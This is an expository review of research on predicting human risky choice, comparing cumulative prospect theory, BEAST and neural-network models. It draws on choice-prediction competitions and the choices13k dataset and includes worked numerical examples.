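He, Analytis and Bhatia (2021), in *The Wisdom of Model Crowds*, used the first method. They coded 58 published models of risky choice and collected 19 datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 1,800 choice problems and 76,910 choices by 825 people. Each person had answered at least 50 problems, and no lottery had more than two payoffs. Twelve datasets contain only gains, and the other seven also contain losses. The researchers split each person's choices into ten parts, fitted every model to nine of them and predicted the tenth, and repeated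 this until they had predicted every choice once.

Cumulative prospect theory with Prelec's weighting function had the lowest mean squared error, both for gains and for mixed lotteries, which have gains and losses. It also made the fewest wrong predictions for mixed lotteries, but a model in which a deliberative and an emotional system jointly determine the choice made the fewest for gains. The best models predicted about 16% of choices wrongly for gains and 29% for mixed lotteries. Many different models were each the best predictor for at least 2% of people. Averaging the predictions of the five or ten models that had fitted a person best worked better than any single model.

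He and colleagues also sorted the models by their psychological assumptions. For gains, models with a curved utility function were wrong 17% of the time on average, against 34% for models without one. Models that transform probabilities were wrong 21% of the time, against 30% for the others. Both differences were smaller for mixed lotteries. They concluded that curved utility and transformed probabilities matter most for predicting risky choice.

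The result provides little evidence about rank dependence, because in nine of the twelve datasets with gains, every lottery has a single non-zero payoff, so cumulative and separable weighting give it the same value. The comparison by He and colleagues also left out models whose predictions require simulation, because these are hard to fit to individuals. One of them was BEAST, which had already beaten versions of prospect theory in open competition.

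### The competitions of 2015 and 2018

Erev and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on which problems or rival models they favoured. Their 2015 competition (CPC15) had 150 problems. They chose 30 to reproduce 14 known anomalies, including Allais's paradox and loss aversion, and a computer drew the other 120 at random. Entrants could see the results for the first 30 problems and half of the random ones. The organisers ran the experiment on the remaining 60 after publishing their baseline model, and revealed those problems only after the submission deadline.

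To make a random problem, the computer drew an expected value between −10 and 30 for the first option. Half the time, this option was a sure amount. Otherwise it was usually a lottery with two payoffs, whose probabilities came from a fixed list between 1% and 99%. The computer then drew the difference in expected value between the options as the average of five random numbers between −20 and 20, so most differences were small, with a standard deviation of about 5. It generated the second option to match the resulting expected value, and half the time it spread that option's higher payoff over several amounts. In about one problem in five, participants did not see the second option's probabilities.

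The participants were students at two Israeli universities, and they played for real money, in shekels. (In a pilot study, more than 30% of people had accepted a hypothetical gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000.) Each participant faced 30 problems and chose 25 times in each. They made the first five choices from the description alone, and after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. Models had to predict how often participants chose the second option in each block of five choices.

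All 14 effects appeared, but they tended to be weaker than in the original experiments. Only 58% of choices were for a sure 3 over an 80% chance of 4, whereas 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents chose the sure 3,000 in 1979. In 46 of the first 60 random problems, participants saw all the probabilities and the options had different expected values. Before feedback, participants chose the option with the higher expected value 64% of the time in these problems, and the other option was significantly more popular in only two of the 46. A model that starts from expected value therefore already predicts much of the behaviour in such problems.

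Researchers submitted 25 models. Fourteen were variants of BEAST, seven used machine learning or similar statistical methods, and three were versions of prospect theory whose parameters varied with the situation. The twelve highest-ranked models were all variants of BEAST. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, put the error of the best prospect theory entry at about 0.018, or 187% of BEAST's. That is no better than the organisers' benchmark of expected utility with added noise. However, four fifths of the scored choices came after feedback and some problems hid the probabilities, and cumulative prospect theory in its usual form covers neither case.

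The 2018 competition (CPC18) allows a fairer comparison. The organisers added 120 random problems to the earlier 150 and now let both options have up to ten payoffs. Altogether, 926 people made 694,500 choices. The winner was a machine-learning model that took BEAST's predictions as one of its inputs. Nobody entered prospect theory, so Plonsky and colleagues fitted it after the competition, using only the first five choices in problems with stated probabilities. They fitted it to 182 of these problems and predicted the other 48.

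| Model | Prediction error (MSE) | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.2 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with a logit choice rule | 0.0198 | 7.2 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 3.2 |
| Cumulative prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 0.97 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.57 |

In decision by sampling, people tally how often a payoff or probability beats others that come to mind. The priority heuristic compares two lotteries one feature at a time, starting with their worst payoffs. Cumulative prospect theory depends heavily on the logit rule, because without it the theory predicts that everyone will choose the same lottery, which rarely comes close to happening.

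The last column gives each model's error as the number of people you would have to observe to predict equally well. Suppose you want to predict how often the next person will choose a lottery. You could use the average of n people you have already observed. If S² is the variance between people, your expected squared error is S² + S²/n, since the next person differs from the true average and your estimate of that average is imprecise. If you use a model instead, the expected squared error is S² + D², where D² is the model's squared error against the true average. The two methods are equally good when

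n = S²/D².

The published scores imply that S² is about 0.135. The observed shares are averages over about 120 people, so sampling error adds 0.135/120 = 0.0011 to each model's measured error. Subtracting this from BEAST's 0.0100 leaves D² = 0.0089, so BEAST's score, S²/D², is about 15. The priority heuristic scores below one, which means it predicts the shares less accurately than a single person's choices do.

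Plonsky and colleagues thought BEAST was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its main assumptions concern the effects of feedback. Its parameters also had to describe choices after feedback, whereas the cumulative theory's parameters only had to describe choices without it. However, BEAST simulates a population of people with different parameters, while the cumulative theory had one set of parameters for everybody. Letting parameters differ between people might have reduced the cumulative theory's error.

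The fitted curves are also far from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates. The utility exponent is 0.91, λ is 1.14 and the weighting function is nearly straight, giving a 1% chance a weight of 0.017, compared with 0.055 in 1992. The best version of the theory is therefore close to expected value with noise on randomly drawn problems.

### How BEAST predicts a choice

For lotteries with stated probabilities and no feedback, BEAST simulates many people, each of whom chooses in four steps. It has no utility function or weighting function.

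1. Compute the difference between the two lotteries' expected values.
2. Imagine the outcome of both lotteries one, two or three times, and average the differences between the imagined payoffs.
3. Add the results of the first two steps, plus a random error. The error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation that varies from person to person between 0 and 7. (There is no error if one lottery dominates the other.)
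4. Choose the first lottery if the total favours it, and otherwise the second.

The imagined outcomes come in pairs, because the person applies the same level of luck to both lotteries. For example, one lottery might offer a 25% chance of 3 and the other a 20% chance of 4. At a luck level of 0.67, both pay nothing. At 0.77, the first pays 3 and the second pays nothing. At 0.87, the first pays 3 and the second pays 4.

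Each imagined pair comes from one of four "sampling tools". The unbiased tool uses the stated probabilities. The uniform tool gives every payoff in a lottery the same chance. The sign tool uses the stated probabilities but replaces every gain with the same large gain and every loss with the same large loss, so that only the sign matters. The pessimistic tool returns each lottery's worst payoff if the best payoff in the problem is positive and the two lotteries' worst payoffs are clearly different. Otherwise it works like the uniform tool. With the parameters that Erev and colleagues estimated, people use the unbiased tool for 49% of draws on average and each of the others for 17%.

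Consider a choice between 2 for sure and a lottery that pays 101 with a 1% chance and otherwise 1. Both have an expected value of 2, so the first step contributes nothing. The imagined differences are as follows:

| Tool | Share of draws | Lottery's payoff minus the sure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 49% | +99 with a 1% chance, otherwise −1 |
| Uniform | 17% | +99 with a 50% chance, otherwise −1 |
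| Pessimistic | 17% | same as uniform, because the worst payoffs (2 and 1) are too similar |
| Sign | 17% | 0, because every payoff is a gain |

The 101 therefore comes up in about 17% of draws (0.49 × 0.01 + 0.17 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.5). Since people make between one and three draws, about 31% of them imagine the 101 at least once. Their average difference is at least +32, which is too large for the random error to reverse, so they choose the lottery. The other 69% see a disadvantage of at most 1, and the random error leads about 36% of them to choose the lottery anyway. The predicted share choosing the lottery is 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.36, or about 55%.

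In the experiment, people also chose this lottery 55% of the time before feedback. Erev and colleagues used this problem, among others, to set the parameters, so the match is not an independent success. But it shows how apparent overweighting of a rare event can occur without a weighting function w. Without the sign tool, a payoff with probability p comes up in about 0.20 + 0.59p of the draws in problems like this one. This straight line lies above the diagonal for small probabilities and below it for large ones, much like an inverse S. Someone fitting a weighting function to the simulated choices would conclude that people overweight the 1% chance.

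The two explanations still predict different choices. A person who gave the 1% chance of 101 a weight of 0.17 and the other payoff a weight of 0.83 would value the lottery at 18 and would almost never choose the sure 2. BEAST predicts a nearly even split, because in that model most people never imagine getting the 101.

The value of a lottery in BEAST also depends on the other option (context dependence), as the common-ratio effect illustrates. When the choice is between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, the pessimistic tool compares the worst payoffs, 3 and 0, and favours the sure amount. When both probabilities are divided by four, the worst payoff is 0 in both lotteries, so the pessimistic tool works like the uniform one. It then assigns the 3 and the 4 the same probability, which favours the 4. In the experiment, the share of participants choosing the 4 rose from 42% to 61%.

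BEAST also explains why feedback weakens or reverses many anomalies. For example, the share of people choosing the lottery with a rare payoff of 101 fell from 55% to between 42% and 45% after they saw the payoffs. In the model, people who get feedback use the unbiased sampling tool more often and rely on outcomes they have seen, which seldom include the rare one.

### Why the contests disagree

Agassi and Plonsky added BEAST to He and colleagues' analysis to explain why cumulative prospect theory had won one comparison and BEAST the others. They first discarded four of the 19 datasets. In three, the problem labels did not match the original experiment. In the fourth, many people had answered the same problem twice, so some test answers also appeared in the fitting data. This left 15 datasets with 1,565 problems.

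They also built a more flexible version, AdaBEAST. It drops the separate term for expected value, lets each tool have its own frequency, and allows a few people to make many draws. If those draws are unbiased, these people end up close to expected value anyway.

Cumulative prospect theory with Prelec's weighting function still predicted best when the models were fitted to some of people's answers and tested on the same people's remaining answers. The original BEAST did reasonably well on mixed lotteries and badly on gains. AdaBEAST came fifth on mixed lotteries and tenth on gains, but it was clearly worse than the winner, statistically, only on mixed lotteries.

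Agassi and Plonsky then looked at each dataset separately. BEAST's poor results for gains came largely from experiments by Neil Stewart and colleagues, who had designed their problems to show that the set of lotteries a person sees changes that person's choices. AdaBEAST beat all 58 other models on the datasets made up entirely of randomly selected problems. There are only two such datasets, and one comes from the project for which Erev and colleagues built BEAST, but the result agrees with the competitions, which also drew most of their problems at random.

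In the second analysis, Agassi and Plonsky predicted the choices of new people. For each person, they averaged a model's predictions for everyone else who had faced the same problem, again without using any answers to that problem. On mixed lotteries, cumulative prospect theory still had the lowest error, but BEAST and AdaBEAST were now both in the top three and did not differ significantly from it. On gains, the best model was salience theory, in which people attend most to payoffs that stand out, and AdaBEAST did not differ significantly from it.

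The cumulative theory has a clear advantage only in predicting people it has already been fitted to, and this advantage is largest when an experimenter has designed the problems. Agassi and Plonsky attribute this to its parameters, which can adapt to the quirks of one person in one experiment. BEAST is more rigid, which reduces its accuracy for familiar people but less so for new ones. Even their second analysis, which tested predictions for new people, used the same problems and setting from a single experiment. The competitions tested new problems on new participants, although these were again students from the same two universities.

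### Good predictions and psychological mechanisms

He and colleagues had inferred from their rankings that transformed payoffs and probabilities are key to predicting choices. AdaBEAST uses neither and ranks near the top, so a model can predict well without them. One can object that the uniform tool is probability weighting under another name, since it treats every two-payoff lottery as an even chance. Agassi and Plonsky reply that a weighting function converts each stated probability in a consistent way, while the uniform tool ignores the probabilities and would work the same if they were not stated. The objection has some merit, because the two mechanisms produce similar curves when averaged over many choices. For the same reason, accurate prediction does not show which of them people use.

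Cumulative prospect theory is also so flexible that fitting people's choices well gives it little support. Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang estimated in 2023 that, with enough data, the theory would predict well for almost any pattern of choices that respects stochastic dominance.

The same caution applies to BEAST. Erev and colleagues trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, on 13 features that describe the tendencies in BEAST, such as the difference in expected value and the chance that one option pays more than the other. Its error on the 60 test problems was identical to BEAST's, although it doesn't model mental sampling or any other way people reach a decision. Trained only on the numbers that define each problem, the same method would have finished last in the competition. BEAST's success therefore depends more on which features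 of a problem it uses than on the particular process that combines them. The features for expected value and for the chance of a better payoff were the most important, and removing the features for any one of the other three tendencies made little difference to accuracy.

BEAST also clearly fails to describe what happens in one person's head. It assumes that people make fresh mental draws before every choice, so they should often switch between options when they face the same problem repeatedly. Participants repeated their previous choice 87% of the time before feedback and 83% after it, while BEAST predicts less than 65%. Erev and colleagues point out that people could keep the same draws from one choice to the next, which would raise the repetition rate without changing the predicted choice shares. Data on shares alone therefore cannot distinguish these two versions of the model.

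## How neural networks replace the utility and weighting curves

The versions of prospect theory in these contests all used formulas that a researcher had chosen in advance, and the laboratory studies showed how much this choice can affect the measured curves. Neural networks can avoid this problem because they can represent curves of almost any shape. The researcher keeps the structure of the theory, such as a sum of weighted utilities, and the networks learn the curves inside it from the data.

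### Networks as adjustable curves

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the products and an adjustable constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation function. The multipliers and constants are the network's parameters. A common activation function is max(0, z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

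Three neurons are enough for a rough copy of Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting curve for gains:

w(p) ≈ 1.86 max(0, p) − 1.20 max(0, p − 0.1) + 2.22 max(0, p − 0.9)

Each neuron changes the slope of the network's curve at one point. The slope is 1.86 up to a probability of 10%, 0.66 between 10% and 90%, and 2.88 above 90%, so the three straight pieces form an inverse S. The network's curve is never more than 0.08 away from the original weighting curve. More neurons would add more bends and bring it closer.

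Kurt Hornik proved in 1991 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired, if its activation function is continuous, bounded and not constant. Kidger and Lyons later extended the result to networks with many narrow layers and to activation functions with no upper bound, according to *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks* (2022). These theorems establish that a suitable network exists, but not how much data it takes to find the right parameters. The bounded range also matters in practice, because a utility network trained on payoffs of up to $100 contains no information about the utility of $1,000.

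### Fitting the curves to choice shares

The networks are trained on choice problems and the share of people who chose each lottery. NYU's *A very quick primer on risky choice and prospect theory* shows an example from choices13k, a dataset of online choices on 13,006 problems. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) introduced the dataset in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. Lottery A pays 26 with a 95% chance and otherwise loses 1. Lottery B pays 21 with a 95% chance and otherwise 23. A has the higher expected value, 24.65 against 21.10, but the 15 participants chose B 63% of the time. The model receives the payoffs and probabilities and is trained to predict a value as close as possible to 0.63.

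Fitting means choosing parameters that make the prediction error on the training problems small, in the hope that the error on unseen problems will be small too, as Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths explain in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*. The usual method is gradient descent. The computer starts with arbitrary parameters, predicts the shares and works out how much the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this thousands of times. This requires predictions that change smoothly with the parameters, which the logit choice rule provides. If the model always predicted that everyone picks the higher-valued lottery, a small change in a curve would usually leave the prediction at 0 or 1, and the computer could not tell which way to move the parameters.

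One step can be worked out by hand. Suppose that A pays $100 with a 50% chance and otherwise nothing, and that B pays $40 for sure. Start with u(x) = x/100, a straight weighting function and a sensitivity of θ = 5. Then V(A) = 0.50, V(B) = 0.40, and the predicted share for A is

1 / (1 + e^(−5 × 0.10)) = 0.62.

Now suppose that only 45% of people chose A. The logit rule gives 0.45 when 5 × [V(A) − V(B)] = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. If V(B) stays at 0.40, V(A) must fall to 0.36. Since V(A) = w(0.5) × u(100), this could happen because people underweight even chances, with linear utility and w(0.5) falling from 0.50 to 0.36. It could also happen because people value extra dollars less as a prize grows, with a straight weighting function and u(100) falling from 1 to 0.72. Raising u(40) to 0.54 while V(A) stays at 0.50 would fit just as well. Lowering θ would not, since that can only bring the share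 down to 50%.

Gradient descent changes all of these values at once. At the starting point, the squared error is 0.030. Raising w(0.5) by 0.01 would increase it by about 0.004, raising u(100) by 0.01 would increase it by about 0.002, and raising u(40) by 0.01 would reduce it by about 0.004. With θ fixed and a step size of 0.1, one step moves w(0.5) to 0.46, u(100) to 0.98 and u(40) to 0.44, and the predicted share drops to 51%. After a few more steps the prediction settles at 45%, with w(0.5) = 0.44, u(100) = 0.97 and u(40) = 0.46. Infinitely many other combinations of values also fit perfectly, and a different starting point would have led to one of them.

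Telling the explanations apart requires other problems, such as a choice between an even chance of $50 and $20 for sure. If w(0.5) is 0.36 and utility is linear, 48% of people should choose the gamble. If the weighting function is straight and utility flattens only above $50, 56% should. A single problem would need about 130 people before this gap was twice its standard error, and choices13k has an average of 16 people per problem. The evidence therefore has to be combined across many problems that depend on the same parts of the curves. A network can do this because its parameters affect neighbouring values together, so a problem with a prize of $95 also helps to determine u(100).

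Some problems must also include lotteries with two or more gains because, as with certainty equivalents, lotteries with a single gain do little to separate utility from weighting.

### From expected utility to an unrestricted network

In 2021, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used this approach to compare classes of theories in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Each class makes assumptions about how people value lotteries, which the researchers built into the layout of a network. They then trained the network to find the best theory that satisfies those assumptions.

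| Model | Formula | What the data determine | Assumption it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | V(A) = Σ pᵢxᵢ | only θ | |
| Neural EU | V(A) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) | u | money counts at face value |
| Neural PT | V(A) = Σ w(pᵢ)u(xᵢ) | u, w | probabilities count at face value |
| Neural CPT | V(A) = Σ πᵢu(xᵢ), with πᵢ from w+ or w− | u, w+, w− | a payoff's weight depends only on its own probability |
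| Value-based network | V(A) = f(all payoffs and probabilities of A) | f | the value is a sum with one term per payoff |
| Context-dependent network | P(A) = g(all payoffs and probabilities of A and B) | g | each lottery has a value of its own |

All the models except the last turn values into shares with the logit rule.

Neural EU passes every payoff through the same network, multiplies the results by the stated probabilities and adds them up. The utility function can have any shape, including one without a bend at zero. But because the probabilities enter unchanged, the model obeys the independence axiom, so it can reproduce the 1979 choices between 3,000 and 4,000 only to the extent that noise can explain them.

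Neural PT adds a second network for the weighting function w. A curved w is enough to violate independence, so neural PT can explain choices that do. It uses separable weighting, applying the same curve to gains and losses and to payoffs of every rank. Neural EU is the special case in which this curve is a straight line.

Neural CPT has separate networks for u, w+ and w−, and calculates the decision weights πᵢ with the 1992 formula. For a lottery with a 10% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of $50, the w+ network receives 0.10 and 0.50, whereas the w network in neural PT receives 0.10 and 0.40.

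Neural CPT has more curves than neural PT, but it does not contain neural PT as a special case. According to Peterson and colleagues, this is because neural CPT cannot violate stochastic dominance. Separable weighting can rank a dominated lottery higher, as in the earlier $99 example, and no increasing w+ and u can reproduce that ranking in the cumulative formula. Neural PT does not contain neural CPT either. In a lottery with two gains, the better one with probability p and the other with probability q, the lower gain has weight w(q) under separable weighting and w(p + q) − w(p) under cumulative weighting. These are equal for all p and q only if w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q), which makes w a straight line. For lotteries over gains, the two classes therefore overlap only where both reduce to expected utility, and either could predict better.

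This argument requires the learned curves to increase everywhere, which an ordinary network does not guarantee. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) describe two general remedies in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. The soft remedy adds a penalty to the error wherever the curve slopes downward. Training usually checks the slope only at points in the data, so the curve may still fall elsewhere, such as at tiny probabilities that no choice problem in the data includes. The hard remedy allows only non-negative multipliers and an increasing activation function, so the network cannot produce a decreasing curve.

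The hard remedy can be too strict for probability weighting. A network with non-negative multipliers and only max(0, z) neurons can form only curves whose slope never falls. An inverse S needs a slope that falls and then rises, which the three-neuron copy above produces with its negative multiplier, −1.20. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network can avoid this limit by alternating layers of neurons that level off on the left with layers of neurons that level off on the right. With three such hidden layers, its curve can pass through any finite set of increasing points. A researcher who forces the curves to increase therefore needs to check that the method can still produce an inverse S, because a method that can't would restrict the shape in advance, as a formula does.

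The value-based network takes all the payoffs and probabilities of one lottery and returns a single number, so the effect of one payoff can depend on the others in any way. The network could learn to assign lower values to lotteries with many payoffs, or learn Birnbaum's rule that attention shifts to worse outcomes. But it still values each lottery on its own, which limits its predictions. Suppose that 60% of people choose A over B and 60% choose B over C, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases. Under the logit rule these odds multiply, so the predicted odds of choosing A over C must be 2.25 to 1, which means 69% of people choose A. Every model in the table from expected value to the value-based network makes this prediction, whatever its curves look like.

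The context-dependent network drops this restriction. It receives both lotteries and returns the predicted share directly, so the attraction of one lottery can depend on the other, and choices can even be cyclical. BEAST belongs to this class. Peterson and colleagues use the context-dependent network to estimate how well any model could predict, since its only constraint is that its output must change smoothly. They also define classes between the extremes, in which a lottery's value is still a sum of utilities times weights but the curves respond to their surroundings:

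V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ, c₁) × w(pᵢ, c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ can contain other payoffs or probabilities from the same lottery or from both lotteries. For example, if c₁ contains all the payoffs in the problem, the utility of $50 may depend on whether the other lottery offers $100.

If a class of models predicts choices in new problems better than a smaller class it contains, and there is plenty of data, the extra assumption in the smaller class must be reducing its accuracy. With little data, the larger class may predict worse even if that assumption is false, because the larger class also fits noise. Peterson and colleagues therefore trained each model on increasing amounts of data.

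Reichman and colleagues argue that extracting a simple theory from a trained, unrestricted network can be computationally infeasible even when the network predicts very well. Their example is a rule that uses an option's yes-or-no features, such as whether a car is electric, to determine whether someone picks it. A computer can quickly find weights that fit the data if each feature may have any weight. Requiring each feature to count fully or not at all makes the rule easier to interpret, but finding a rule that fits is then NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for long lists of features. Building the theory into the network from the beginning avoids the extraction step, since researchers can plot the learned u and w directly.

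### Pre-training on simulated choices

Flexible networks perform badly when data are scarce. Bourgin and colleagues report that an ordinary neural network, given only the numbers that define each problem, had an error of 0.0739 on the test problems of the 2015 competition, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST. Their three-step solution was to have the network learn from an existing theory before it learned from people.

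1. Generate many choice problems that no one has answered, and compute what the theory predicts for each. Bourgin and colleagues drew about 100,000 problems in the style of the 2015 competition and 85,000 in the style of 2018, and used BEAST's predictions as the answers.
2. Train a network on these simulated answers until it imitates the theory closely.
3. Continue training on the much smaller set of human choices, with very small steps. The step size was one thousandth of the original, so that the network would correct the theory's mistakes without losing what it had learned.

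| | 2015 competition | 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST (the version for that year) | 0.0099 | 0.0070 |
| Winning entry | 0.0088 | 0.0057 |
| Best earlier combination of machine learning and BEAST | 0.0070 | |
| Network pre-trained on BEAST | 0.0053 | 0.0048 |

The errors cover choices before and after feedback, so they are not comparable with those of cumulative prospect theory in the previous section.

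The improvement over the 2018 winner, which came from members of the same group, is about 16%, but both sets of test answers were public by then. Bourgin and colleagues warn that researchers who keep choosing models by their scores on a published test set gradually fit the models to that set. They collected choices13k partly for this reason. On that larger dataset, pre-training helped most when there were few human choices. With 1% of the training problems, the pre-trained network had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for one without pre-training. With all of them, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. A theory's predictions can therefore substitute for data, but with more than 10,000 problems the network can learn nearly everything useful in BEAST from the choices.

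Bourgin and colleagues left open whether expected utility or prospect theory would work as well as BEAST for generating the simulated answers. Their method also loses interpretability, because the network takes both lotteries as input and has no separate part for utility or weighting. It therefore produces no curve to compare with the one from 1992.

### A network derived from axioms

Economists have also arrived at neural networks by relaxing the axioms of expected utility. Ke and Zhao (2023), in *From Local Utility to Neural Networks*, begin with a version of Allais's problem. Most people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of $1.5 million, an 87% chance of $1 million and a 3% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $1.5 million to a 13% chance of $1 million, and together these preferences violate the independence axiom. Ke and Zhao then make the two options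 in each problem more similar. In the first, the sure $1 million is now compared with a 1% chance of $1.5 million, a 98.7% chance of $1 million and a 0.3% chance of $0.5 million. In the second, the chances of the larger prizes fall to 1% and 1.3%, and both lotteries otherwise pay $0.5 million. They expect the preference for certainty to be too weak here to reverse anyone's choice. They offer no data for this, but cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 curves also predicts a reversal in the original problems and none in the modified ones.

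Independence might therefore hold between similar lotteries even if it fails between very different ones. Ke and Zhao show that requiring full independence in a small region around every lottery would make it hold everywhere, so they use a weaker axiom. This axiom covers any two lotteries, z and z′, that a person finds equally good. For any x close enough to z and any y close enough to z′, the person must prefer x to y exactly when they prefer a mixture of x and z (a given chance of playing x, and otherwise z) to the same mixture of y and z′. Ke and Zhao prove that complete, transitive and continuous preferences satisfy this axiom if and only if a continuous utility function with finitely many linear pieces represents them. Computer scientists had already shown that these are exactly the functions computed by networks of neurons that output max(0, input).

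This network takes as input the probability that a lottery assigns to each possible prize, whereas the utility network in neural EU takes an amount of money. Each neuron in the first hidden layer calculates an expected utility and compares it with a threshold. The later layers combine the results, as if the person had several attitudes to risk and the lottery determined which ones applied.

A special neuron can represent the appeal of certainty. Suppose that a lottery's value is its expected payoff in thousands, plus a bonus from this neuron of 5 × max(0, p − 0.9) for each prize with probability p. The sure 3,000 is worth 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3.2. When both probabilities are divided by four, the values are 0.75 and 0.80, so the preference reverses, as it did for Kahneman and Tversky's respondents. The bonus also violates stochastic dominance. An even chance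 of 3,000 or 3,010 is better than 3,000 for sure, but it earns no bonus and is worth only 3.005. The axioms do not include dominance, so the model permits these violations, which cumulative prospect theory was designed to exclude.

Hsieh, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Logit neural-network utility*, added the logit rule and tested the model on human choices. They prove that choice shares fit the model if and only if four axioms hold. The first three are that every available option has some chance of being chosen, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, and that small changes in a lottery do not make its choice share jump. The fourth is a stronger form of Ke and Zhao's condition that also applies to choice frequencies. The model is a value-based network in Peterson and colleagues' classification, so it also makes the 69% prediction.

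Hsieh and colleagues used the 2018 competition without the problems that hid probabilities or had correlated payoffs. This left 169 problems for fitting and 45 for testing, and they pooled choices from before and after feedback. These are the errors on the test problems:

| Model | Prediction error (MSE) |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a separate utility for every payoff | 0.1947 |
| Expected utility, u(x) = (β/α)(e^(αx) − 1) | 0.0198 |
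| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.0198 |
| Network whose first layer contains only expected utilities of this exponential form (best of several) | 0.0197 |
| Network with added neurons for certainty and for losses | 0.0174 |

The top row shows that free curves can overfit small samples. Expected utility with a separate utility value for every payoff fitted the training problems much better than the exponential form did, but its error on the test problems was ten times as large. Neural EU could also overfit 169 problems, although its smooth curve shares information between nearby payoffs, unlike the separate values.

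Hsieh and colleagues dealt with the shortage of data by building behavioural findings into the network's first layer. One kind of neuron responds when a single prize has a probability near one. The other kind calculates the expected amount by which a lottery's payoffs lie on one side of a reference point. It also has a threshold, so it can represent loss aversion for large losses only. The reference points and thresholds are not fixed in advance. Adding only the first kind of neuron did not help (the lowest error was 0.0201). The best design used both kinds and one more hidden layer.

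A 12% improvement on 45 problems is modest evidence. The improvement is about 1.4 times the standard deviation across 15 training runs, and that standard deviation reflects only the randomness of training, not which problems happened to be in the test set. It is reassuring that all nine versions of the design with both kinds of neuron and one extra layer beat expected utility, with errors between 0.0168 and 0.0188.

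Nearly all of the improvement came from the 25 test problems that involve both gains and losses. On these problems the network had an error of 0.0116, compared with 0.0224 for expected utility and 0.0228 for cumulative prospect theory. But the network's figure comes from the run with the lowest test error of the 15, so it understates the network's typical error. On the other 20 problems, the published figures imply errors of about 0.0161 for this run and 0.0166 for expected utility, so even the best run was hardly better there.

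The cumulative theory did no better than expected utility, and its fitted weighting function was nearly straight. Several features of the comparison put the theory at a disadvantage. The test set contains none of the problems that Erev and colleagues designed to show classic anomalies, and most of the pooled choices came after feedback, when people tend to underweight rare events. Hsieh and colleagues also used one weighting function for both gains and losses and assumed that people are risk seeking for losses, which the data did not support. But dropping that assumption made the predictions on new problems slightly worse.

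Hsieh and colleagues object that Peterson and colleagues' models have no axioms behind them and may violate transitivity. Hsieh and colleagues aim for accurate prediction within a coherent economic framework, and their axioms exclude any effect of one lottery on the value of another. A theory of consistent preferences needs this exclusion, but a description of actual choices should drop it if people value a lottery differently depending on the alternative. Comparing the value-based and context-dependent networks in Peterson and colleagues' hierarchy tests whether people do this, because the two networks differ only in that assumption.

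## What the learned models found in nearly 10,000 choice problems

Telling these classes of models apart takes far more data than laboratory studies had produced. The largest earlier dataset held fewer than 300 choice problems, while Peterson and colleagues used 9,831. On these problems, a learned weighting function improved predictions only a little. Predictions improved much more when a model let the value of one lottery depend on the other lottery.

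### The experiment and its payment rule

The choices come from choices13k, whose participants worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Bourgin and colleagues drew the problems at random from about 100,000 they had generated in the style of the 2015 competition. They had removed every problem used in the competition, including the 30 its organisers chose to reproduce known anomalies.

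Each participant faced 20 problems. In 16 of them, the screen showed after every choice what the chosen lottery had paid and what the other one would have paid. In the other four, participants chose without this feedback. Bourgin and colleagues excluded anyone who picked the same side of the screen in more than 80% of trials, which catches people who keep pressing one button but not people who press both at random. They collected 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, and the 2021 study analysed 9,831 problems. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, reused these data and describe them as the problems without ambiguity, which means that participants saw every probability. (They give the number as 8,931, apparently with two digits swapped.)

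Participants received $0.75 plus a bonus. At the end, the computer drew one of the rewards they had earned and paid 10% of it, so a drawn reward of 50 added $5. If the drawn reward was negative, the bonus was zero. The incentives were also weak. In problems of this kind, one lottery's expected value is typically about 5 higher than the other's, so the better lottery pays about 50 cents more on average if the computer draws a reward from that problem. The chance of that was one in 20, so choosing the better lottery throughout a problem, rather than the other one, earned a participant about 2.5 cents more on average.

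The floor at zero matters for measuring loss aversion. Given a choice between nothing for sure and an even chance of winning or losing 50, a participant who thought only about the bonus would gamble, because the expected bonus is $2.50 and a loss would not take any money away. If both lotteries could only lose, such a participant would have no reason to prefer either. Their utility function would be flat below zero, with λ = 0. In the 1992 experiment, both gains and losses were hypothetical. In choices13k, gains could earn real money but losses could not take it away, so the rule rewarded people for ignoring losses. Any loss aversion in these data is a dislike of negative numbers on a screen, and it may understate how people react to losing their own money.

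### From expected utility to the unrestricted network

Peterson and colleagues trained each model on increasing numbers of problems, up to about 9,000, and tested it on about 1,000 others. They plotted prediction error, averaged over 50 runs, against training set size. They also counted how often a model predicted the majority choice, meaning its predicted share fell on the same side of 50% as the observed share.

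With all the training data, neural EU predicted the majority choice in 81.41% of problems, neural PT in 82.33% and the context-dependent network in 84.81%. The learned weighting function therefore adds about 9 correct predictions per 1,000 problems, and a network that takes in both lotteries at once adds about 25 more. Prediction error fell more from neural PT to the value-based network than from neural EU to neural PT, and it fell most from the value-based network to the context-dependent one.

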